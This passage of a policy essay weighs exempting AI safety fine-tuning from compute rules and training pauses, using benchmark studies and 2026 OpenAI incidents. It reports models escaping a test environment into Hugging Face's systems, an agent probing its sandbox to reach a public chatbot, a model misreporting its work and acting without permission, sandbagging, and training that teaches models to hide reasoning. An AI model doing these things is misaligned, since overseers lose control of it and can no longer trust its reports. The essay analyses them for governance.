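| Matching confidence to accuracy | Root-mean-square calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat refusals | GCG; human-written; TAP | −28.4%; −31.4%; −42.8% |
| Ethical conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
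| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP chemical; cyber; biological | −81.1%; −86.0%; −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks tracked capability. Correlations with training compute, which the researchers knew or could estimate for 21 of the chat models, mostly gave the same result. Image models showed a similar split. Scores on a test using naturally confusing photographs had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy, while scores on a test using doctored images had a −41.8% correlation.

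The choice of metric can reverse the result for a single property. The Brier score is a common measure of how well a model judges its own certainty, and lower is better. Ren and colleagues split it into two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + average of p(1 − p),

where p is the model's chance of being right at a given level of confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence scores 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% scores 0.09. Both judge their certainty perfectly, and the second wins only because it knows more. Across the chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, against 20.1% for the calibration error alone.

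These results help an inspector choose evidence about the example run. A higher score on MT-Bench or TruthfulQA would not show that the 30,000 safety prompts had worked, because the helpfulness prompts could have raised both. Better calibration or greater resistance to jailbreaks would be stronger evidence. But the correlations were measured across different models, so they do not show whether a particular run is safety or capability training. For example, TruthfulQA scores track capability closely across models, yet RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's TruthfulQA score while hardly changing its exam results.

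### Challenges and updates

The researchers summarised their work in a forum post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. A commenter objected that newer models tend to be more capable and also to have had more safety work, so a correlation between the two may only reflect how the field developed. Somebody could also lower a benchmark's correlation with capability by choosing models with heavy safety training. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations aren't causal and depend on the models in the sample, but defended them as a starting point for predicting which safety problems will remain as models improve. The researchers also acknowledged in the post that the figures can shift. TruthfulQA scores seemed to correlate less with capability among weaker models, and the researchers expected sycophancy to change in the same way.

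In the largest update, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other tests of the same property. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The pattern was different for tests of refusal and over-refusal, where models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Whether two tests both used an AI model as the judge predicted their agreement better than whether they measured the same property.

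A regulator also can't rely on a single safety score. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks over 134 models and found that they measure three separate abilities. One common factor explained only 47% of the variation, while three explained 77%. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared nine of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues had found independent of capability. Apart from the three jailbreak tests, many hardly correlated with one another.

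Propensity tests still look the most useful for separating safety from capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and their Chatbot Arena ratings. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

### Measured effect before and after

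With suitable tests and copies of the model from before and after the run, known as checkpoints, a regulator could write the line as two conditions. Let C be the model's average score on capability tests, H its rate of harmful answers, and d the largest capability gain that the law tolerates. A run counts as safety fine-tuning if

C(after) − C(before) ≤ d and H(after) < H(before).

Other industries already regulate changes to approved products. Williams and colleagues describe how European drug regulators require only notice of minor changes to an approved medicine but require approval for major ones. Anyone who modifies a certified aircraft must show how the change affects the whole aircraft. For AI, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing either a model's capability profiles before and after a change or its answers to individual questions, and they leave the threshold to policymakers.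 *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a case in which fine-tuning cut the rate at which a model recommended urgent medical care from 29.0% to 10.8%, and notes that the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification contains no numerical threshold for judging such a change.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also doubt that anyone will soon be able to predict how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model. A developer would therefore learn a run's legal status only after finishing it, so a rule about releasing models would fit better than a rule about training them.

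*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two conditions have to work together. Earlier studies of how fine-tuning affects safety had chosen their training settings more or less arbitrarily. Vishnubhotla and colleagues instead fixed a capability goal. They fine-tuned four small models on tasks with checkable answers, picked the version that was most accurate at the task, and measured its answers to 1,840 unsafe requests.

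| Model and training task | Accuracy on the task | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, school mathematics | 45.9% → 68.5% | 5.1% → 6.9% |
| Llama 8B, science with reasoning | 48.1% → 74.1% | 5.1% → 3.6% |
| Qwen 4B, school mathematics | 57.7% → 72.8% | 27.0% → 8.5% |
| Qwen 4B, multiple-choice science | 78.2% → 86.9% | 27.0% → 48.7% |

Training one model on mathematics made it much safer, although this was not safety training. A rule based only on harmful answers would have exempted that training run, even though it raised the model's accuracy by 15 points.

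The last row partly reflects measurement error. The multiple-choice task had taught models to reply with a single letter, even to dangerous requests, and the AI judge labelled many of these meaningless letters unsafe. Other verdicts depended on the choice of questions. After the mathematics training, Llama 8B was safer than the original model on one set of unsafe requests and less safe on another. The study covers supervised fine-tuning of models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to RLHF on a frontier model. An inspector would still have to choose the questions and the judge.

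A developer can also choose which checkpoint to submit. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, a method that pulls a fine-tuned model back towards its earlier safety training. For Llama 8B on mathematics, the safest version gave harmful answers 2.5% of the time and scored 49.7% on the task. Another version gave harmful answers 3.2% of the time and scored 67.8%. A developer seeking an exemption would submit the first version and could then release the second.

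Safety training can lower reasoning scores, so a developer could also pass by adding just enough of it to cancel the gains from helpfulness training and reporting no change. A control run without the safety prompts would reveal this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full example run moves C from 60 to 63 and H from 10% to 4%, and that the helpfulness prompts alone move C to 64 and H to 11%. Adding the safety prompts then lowered C by one point and H by seven percentage points, and all of the capability gain came from the helpfulness prompts. The control roughly doubles the cost of the run, though developers that already keep a helpful-only version have done part of the work.

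A safety run done in good faith can still fail the test. If a developer trains refusals directly into a base model, the run also teaches the model the question-and-answer format, and that alone makes C jump.

### Small gains and hidden abilities

Before-and-after testing needs a great many questions to detect a small gain. If two versions of a model each answer n questions and get about half of them right, the number needed to detect a difference δ four times out of five is roughly

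n = 2 · 0.25 · 2.8² / δ².

Detecting a gain of 5 points takes about 1,600 questions, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 39,000. Testing both versions on the same questions reduces the number. A developer could still stay under the limit by doing ten training runs that each add one point. To catch this, the regulator would have to compare every version with the first checkpoint rather than the previous one.

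Some safety tests also reward behaviour that isn't safe. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) checked four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one benchmark, a model reads records of agents' actions and says which are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69, ahead of five of the 21 models with valid results. Small samples also misled the researchers, because two of the benchmarks seemed to trade off against each other among seven models (a correlation of −0.64) but not among 18 (+0.02). With about 20 models, they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. By a similar calculation, Ren and colleagues could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more with their 26 chat models, so their "low" correlations of around 30% could easily be zero or twice as large.

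A model may also be able to do more than a test shows. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a test that sets an upper limit on how badly a model could behave in a particular use. The evaluator chooses a measure of risk, builds a similar but safer task, gets the best performance it can from the model, and extrapolates from the result. Models can underperform because they avoid harmful tasks, because they imitate people when a stranger strategy would work better, or because they hold back on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Prompting a helpful-only version removes most of the reluctance to do harmful tasks. To counter sandbagging, the evaluator can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself, but that works only if the model also holds back on the training examples. An evaluator who trains on five dangerous tasks and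 tests on five others might never train on the one where the model holds back.

Human feedback is a weak tool for bringing out a model's best answers. If graders can't tell a mediocre answer from the best one the model could give, rewarding the answers they like won't get the model to give the best one.

Refusals make this a practical problem for the example run. Suppose the model answers 60% of a set of dangerous chemistry questions correctly before the run and 40% afterwards, because it now declines many of them. The inspector would record a loss of 20 points. If the inspector fine-tuned the refusals away and the model then scored 66%, the run would turn out to have added 6 points. The inspector needs to put the same effort into eliciting capabilities from both checkpoints, or the refusals will hide what the run's other 70,000 prompts taught.

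### What an inspector can verify

An inspector who has a declared run's code, data, reward definitions and several checkpoints can sample the prompts, test the reward model on known pairs, and repeat a short stretch of training to see whether it leads to roughly the next checkpoint. The inspector should check the settings the computers used as well as the written plan, because a plan would not have revealed the technical error that exposed models' reasoning to the reward at Anthropic. The inspector can then use a digital fingerprint of the final checkpoint to tell whether the developer changed the model between inspection and release.

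Newer tools may help an inspector who has both the original and fine-tuned versions of a model. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small add-on, trained on the original model, that prompts fine-tuned versions to report what their fine-tuning taught them. In one experiment, two models never disclosed a planted behaviour under direct questioning, but did so at rates of 22% and 26% with the add-on. An inspector could use such reports as leads, but a lack of reports would not show that a model has no hidden behaviour.

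Small undeclared runs leave much less evidence. A run of 10²¹ FLOP can finish within a day on a small cluster, and from outside it looks like any other use of the chips. A company that releases a model without declaring such a run hands over no data or reward definitions, and a changed fingerprint shows only that some training took place. Williams and colleagues suggest a rule like the one in European food law, which requires every business to know who supplied a product and who received it. A firm that modifies a model would record which model it started from and what it changed, so that investigators could trace the source after an accident. But if somebody fine-tunes a downloaded model in private and keeps no records, an inspector would have, at best, the modified copy. Comparing it with the public original would show that its behaviour had changed, but not which data changed it or what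 the person wanted.

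## Should safety fine-tuning be exempt?

Only developers who declare their training would use an exemption for safety fine-tuning, so its value depends on what it would lead them to do. People who privately strip the refusals from a downloaded model won't apply for one. The laws in force contain no such exemption. Among the proposed bans, the MIRI draft treaty comes closest, because it lets the treaty's technical body exempt particular activities. Few people have argued directly for or against an exemption, but several have made relevant arguments.

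### Arguments for an exemption

If safety training counts toward a threshold, a developer just below it has a reason to do less of that training. Casper and colleagues want compute accounting to avoid this kind of effect. Where Huang and colleagues' safety tax applies, safety training already reduces the model's reasoning accuracy somewhat, and the law would also give the developer new duties.

For most developers, though, the legal burden is close to zero. A refusal run of 10²¹ FLOP is a ten-thousandth of the European threshold. Counting it matters only to a developer whose other training comes within 0.01% of that threshold, and the European Commission accepts estimates that are off by 30%. The argument is stronger against rules that require permission. Under the MIRI draft, a safety run above 10²² FLOP has to wait for two inspectors, and users are exposed to the fault in the meantime.

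A pause on training would go further and stop developers from repairing models that people already use, while attackers kept looking for prompts that defeat the refusals. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says pacing means giving companies enough time to meet reasonable safety standards (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, wants companies to use the extra time to put serious preventative controls in place (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Neither proposed an exemption for safety fine-tuning, but a pause that forbade it would prevent some of the work they want companies to have time for.

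Developers can do much of that work without changing a model's parameters. They can filter its output, monitor it, cut its access to tools or withdraw it. These measures may be enough for two weeks, but they become less adequate over years, because a filter that detects requests for nerve agents won't detect an AI agent misreporting what it has done. The argument is therefore weak against a short pause and much stronger against one with no end date, such as that in the Sanders–Casar bill.

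A pause can also begin before a model's safety training is finished. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not yet have completed safety and alignment training. Pausing at that point would leave the company with a capable model in its least reliable state. Supporters of a strict pause can answer that the company should lock the model away, since it can't harm anyone if nobody runs it, but that works only if the company also stops using it internally.

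Some laws also expect safety training, among them Europe's ban on sexual deepfakes and China's standard for generative AI. A state can require this training and still count it when regulating capabilities, as Europe does now, and these laws mostly let developers choose the method. But a ban on safety training would conflict with them, because a developer that could not fix a fault with a filter would have to take the model off the market.

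### Arguments against an exemption

The oldest worry about an exemption is that developers would relabel other training as safety fine-tuning. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make a more general argument about compute thresholds. They argue that because there are many defensible ways to measure training compute, companies may choose those that keep their models just below the line. Regulators who know this may then audit training practices, which burdens both sides without making anyone safer. An exemption would add another disputable quantity to the measurement, and Ren and colleagues' work on safetywashing suggests that people would dispute it.

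Legislators can, however, reduce the incentive to relabel capability training as safety training by limiting how much training qualifies for the exemption. Inspectors can also catch crude fraud in a declared run, though they can do less about runs that genuinely serve both purposes.

Another objection is that safety training, even if it works, speeds up release. Habryka makes this complaint about RLHF across the industry, and it also applies to a single model. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pressed on with tasks without asking permission (reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). OpenAI hopes to run more reinforcement learning on the same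 base model and build later GPT-6 models from it. Training for honesty and restraint is thus part of the work left before those models can be released, and exempting that training would bring their release forward.

One can reply that a safety standard is supposed to work this way. If the next model deceives users less, the delay has served its purpose, and slowing the repair benefits nobody. The answer depends on which danger the regulator fears. Faster safety training reduces the danger if it comes mainly from bad behaviour, but anything that hastens release adds to the danger if it comes from the abilities themselves, because thieves could steal the model or users could strip its refusals.

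Scher and colleagues, who wrote the MIRI draft, think current safety training works poorly and that an exemption could give it undeserved credibility. OpenAI, which relies on such training, supports their premise in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), where it says it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" and therefore depends heavily on containment during research. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model behaved well in chat but badly as an agent, which shows how an assurance of safety can mislead.

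This objection is a reason not to treat safety training as proof that a model is safe, but a weaker reason to restrict the training. A law could exempt a safety fine-tuning run without counting it as evidence that the resulting model is safe. The European Commission already refuses to lower a model's classification because of its safeguards, and an exemption could follow the same principle.

The hardest objection to an exemption is that safety training can teach a model to hide what it is doing. OpenAI's heavy penalties on written reasoning had this effect, as did a penalty Google applied by accident. Both had a safety purpose, so an exemption based on purpose would have covered them.

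A legislator could make the exemption depend on the training method. Under OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports them, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. An inspector can check this from the logs of what each grader received. This condition would have disqualified both penalties, but a grader that sees only the final answer can still reward a persuasive falsehood, as Wen and colleagues found. In August 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to conceal their intentions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, points out that written reasoning is not always an accurate account of a model's motives.

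### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026 and published its reasons, so the arguments can be applied to a real case. Before either pause, it had temporarily shut off access to a model built for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of the model had produced new kinds of failure that the pre-release tests missed. While access was paused, the company wrote new evaluations based on the failures and worked on the model's alignment over long tasks.

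The larger pause followed two events. In July, several OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability. OpenAI's internal rulebook, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards at that level during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

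OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while the company used smaller runs and evaluations to gather evidence of alignment. Many workloads involving Astra or cyber abilities also stayed paused until they could be moved to more secure environments. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stresses that research, training and products in general continued.

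The post mentions no exception for safety training in the two-week stop. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals together, so stopping reinforcement learning on those models presumably also stopped any alignment training that was part of it. OpenAI later gave safety work priority but did not exempt it. It moved "safety and alignment workloads" to the new environments first so they could resume sooner, but they had to meet the same security standard as everything else.

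The case lends some support to the idea that a pause should make room for safety work, but it does not show that a regulator could define such work. OpenAI published no list of the workloads it moved first and did not have to justify its choices to anyone outside the company. Research teams may also have reasons to call their work alignment when alignment work gets priority. The case also does not test whether a pause makes deployed models worse, because the two-week stop applied to models that OpenAI had not yet deployed.

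OpenAI also changed the training that followed, and now applies its main alignment techniques at more stages for its most capable models. It is improving reward models to detect unsafe behaviour across more tasks, training models to be honest about their actions and limits, and covering more situations where a model could damage outside systems. These changes make an exemption harder to write. A developer could declare safety training as its own run when it was a separate stage near the end, but when it is spread throughout reinforcement learning, someone has to measure its share of every run.

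The new safeguards add costs that safety runs bear too. OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as one it calls Sol, and puts the cost at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors. By the usual rule of thumb, writing the answers takes about two of every eight operations in reinforcement learning. Monitoring them would then add

0.20 · 2/8 = 0.05,

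or about 5%, to a run's computation. The true figure varies a good deal between workloads.

The second pause bears more directly on exemptions. On 20 September an agent in training was trying to find obscure information without internet access. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the agent began testing its restrictions, reached a public chatbot, asked it a simple question about France and then sent 18 more requests for help with its task. The Romanian news report *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, from Mediafax, says the monitoring system detected the access after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff stopped the run only after about two and a half hours.

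OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and inference "with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The scope depended on the model's capabilities and whether it had tools, not on the purpose of the run. Under that wording, training a top model to refuse typed questions about nerve agents could arguably have continued, since it needs no tools, while the more relevant safety training, teaching an agent to respect network limits, would have stopped.

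The agent did the damage during training, before anyone had decided whether to release the model. Safety training with tools gives a model the same opportunities to escape as any other training with tools, even though its purpose is good. This is a strong argument against exempting such runs from security rules, but it hardly applies to text-only refusal training.

OpenAI also said it would not resume training the model involved. The Business Times' *Another OpenAI sandbox failure lets AI agent reach internet, prompting training pause* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, who asked whether the company would patch the problem and restart as soon as possible, or find the root cause. Mediafax reports that OpenAI planned a new run with additional alignment and testing measures. So OpenAI chose not to train the fault out of this model, but it kept the base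 model of GPT-6.1 Astra for further training. A blanket exemption would let a developer keep patching in both cases.

OpenAI proposed stricter rules for itself in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. It says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing "any frontier reinforcement learning training run", wording that makes no exception for safety runs. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers should review the documentation and that each should be able to veto the run. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

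OpenAI has put part of this into practice. Its Control Room system gives every research task, including reinforcement learning, testing and data processing, its own identifier and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Any task where a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case. By the November report, models had to pass a safety review before staff could use them and another before release. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. By the end of the year, the company was reviewing all such work, and the record contains no sign that it waived the review for safety training.

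Voluntary pauses give outsiders little information. According to Axios, Anthropic said in mid-August that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. About two weeks later, Nolan reported, the company disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents in late July. Adler complained that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. If outsiders learn of a pause only afterwards, they cannot check which training runs it exempted.

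### A purpose exemption with limits

International law has long allowed small amounts of otherwise banned materials for protective purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but permits work with toxic chemicals for purposes it does not prohibit, including protection, as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. Testing a gas mask, detector or antidote may require real nerve agent, so the treaty lets countries make small amounts.

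The treaty's annex on verification sets the limits. A country may hold no more than one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals, including sarin and VX, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. It must make them at a single small facility, which it declares and international inspectors visit. The facility's reaction vessels may hold no more than 100 litres each. One further facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, with the government's approval and a declaration. Laboratories may make less than 100 grams a year for medical, pharmaceutical or research purposes without declaring it, but this exemption doesn't cover protective work.

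Under these rules, protective work, the purpose closest to weapons, gets more scrutiny than medical work and must still be reported. A similar scheme for AI would allow safety fine-tuning in declared runs at declared computing facilities, with limits on the amount of training per run and in total. It would address the relabelling problem without requiring inspectors to determine a developer's intentions, because a developer who lied about the purpose would gain only a small amount of training.

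The comparison fails because FLOP don't measure danger the way kilograms of sarin do. A gram of sarin can hurt only so many people, so a limit in kilograms also limits harm. A limit in FLOP doesn't, because models can be improved with enhancements that take little compute, such as those Davidson and colleagues reviewed. Nerve agent is also used up, whereas a model costs almost nothing to copy.

Protective chemistry also works on samples. A laboratory testing masks needs the same small amount of chemical agent whether the factory makes a thousand masks or a million, because the agent doesn't become part of the mask. Safety fine-tuning has to change the model that people will use. The compute it needs grows with the model's size and with the length of the tasks the model must learn to do safely, so a limit suited to samples may be too low for safety fine-tuning.

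The comparison is unfair to safety training in another way. Sarin is just as dangerous when it is made for a good purpose, but a model may become less dangerous when it learns to refuse harmful requests. A successful safety run looks more like destroying old stocks, which the treaty requires. Finally, few people outside a weapons programme have any use for nerve agent, while training compute relabelled as safety work makes a better product. Developers would therefore face a constant commercial temptation to cheat, on a scale the treaty's inspectors have never had to deal with.

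### Six designs

Two earlier examples help to compare the possible rules. The nerve-agent run is a text-only refusal run of 10²¹ FLOP on a model above every threshold. The mixed run uses 10²² FLOP, and safety prompts make up 30% of its prompts and about 10% of its tokens.

| Design | Safety-only run | Mixed run |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Counts in full; a pause or ban stops it | The same |
| Full exemption | Goes ahead and counts for nothing | Wholly free or wholly regulated, depending on how the law treats mixed purposes |
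| Exemption from the compute count only | Leaves the total unchanged, but still needs any approval and still stops in a pause | 1 to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP comes off the total, depending on the unit |
| Capped exemption for declared runs | Goes ahead once declared, until the allowance runs out | Ineligible unless the developer splits off the safety part |
| Approval conditional on before-and-after tests | Starts provisionally; passes if harm falls and ability doesn't rise | Likely to fail if the helpfulness prompts add ability |
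| Regulating the developer | Falls under the company's general duties | The same |

Having no exemption is the simplest option, and it does little harm under laws that only impose duties. Under a ban or an open-ended pause, however, it prevents developers from using training to fix a known fault, however small the training run.

A full exemption removes that problem but creates the largest incentive to relabel training as safety work. It also needs a single rule for runs that mix safety and capability training. If any safety purpose is enough, developers will add some safety prompts to every run. If safety must be the main purpose, mixed runs will not qualify, and developers will have a reason to separate their safety training. OpenAI has instead spread alignment training over more stages, and a law that favoured separate safety runs would discourage that practice.

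Exempting safety training from the compute count alone affects only developers near a threshold, as in the European worked example. It does not help a developer stopped by a pause, and it requires officials to divide up the computation of every mixed run that matters. It would reduce the burden that concerns Casper and colleagues but would not address the repair argument.

A capped exemption would change a developer's compute count very little. If developers could deduct declared safety training only up to 1% of pre-training compute, the developer in the European example could deduct 0.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 0.6 × 10²⁴, and its total would stay above the threshold at 1.04 × 10²⁵. A developer who relabelled capability training as safety training would face the same 1% limit.

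Under a pause, where an exempt run can go ahead and others can't, a capped exemption matters much more. Suppose the law allowed 10²² FLOP of declared safety training per model per year. At the same eight operations per parameter and token, a model with a trillion parameters could train on

10²² / (8 · 10¹²) = 1.25 · 10⁹ tokens.

The allowance is enough for about six million refusals of 200 tokens each, but only 25,000 agentic tasks of 50,000 tokens. That is ample for chat but tight for agents, which need more than chat-style safety training. The limit would also have to apply to the total for each model, or a developer could repeat exempt runs indefinitely. Even within that limit, a developer that misused the allowance might gain useful capabilities.

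Under conditional approval, a regulator would judge a training run by its results rather than its purpose. Because the results come only after the run, the regulator would have to allow it provisionally and decide afterwards whether the developer may use or release the model. For an urgent repair, the law could let the developer release the repaired model first and submit the test results within a fixed period.

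A safety case is the obvious document for such an approval. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, which it defines to include fine-tuning and applying safeguards. A law that used this definition would require a safety case for the refusal run itself, so its drafters would need a short form for small text-only runs. OpenAI's September incident shows the limits of safety cases. The company's safety case assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, and the run continued for hours despite the alert.

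The sixth design regulates the developer, so regulators would not have to decide which runs count. Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan propose applying duties to companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or on compute. They estimate that five to ten American companies build frontier models, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. At MIRI's prices the refusal run costs about $1,000, so leaving it out of a company's annual spending would not change which companies are covered.

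Their reasons apply particularly to post-training. They estimated in 2025 that it took 10% to 20% of a model's training compute, and expected the share to grow. They also ask whether compute should count when an experimental technique doesn't appreciably improve a model's abilities, a question that also arises for most refusal training. Regulators wouldn't have to answer it if the threshold applied to the developer. Duties could then cover matters that aren't specific to any one model, such as protecting algorithmic secrets and watching for sabotage by insiders. OpenAI's guidelines are similar in that they would hold senior managers answerable for a run's safety case in their performance reviews.

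Such a law would not cover people outside the large companies, including anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model until it stops refusing. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules on models and uses still have a role, which could partly address this. They also leave open how strict the duties on a covered developer should be. If those duties included a pause on training, lawmakers would still have to decide whether the developer could run refusal training during the pause.
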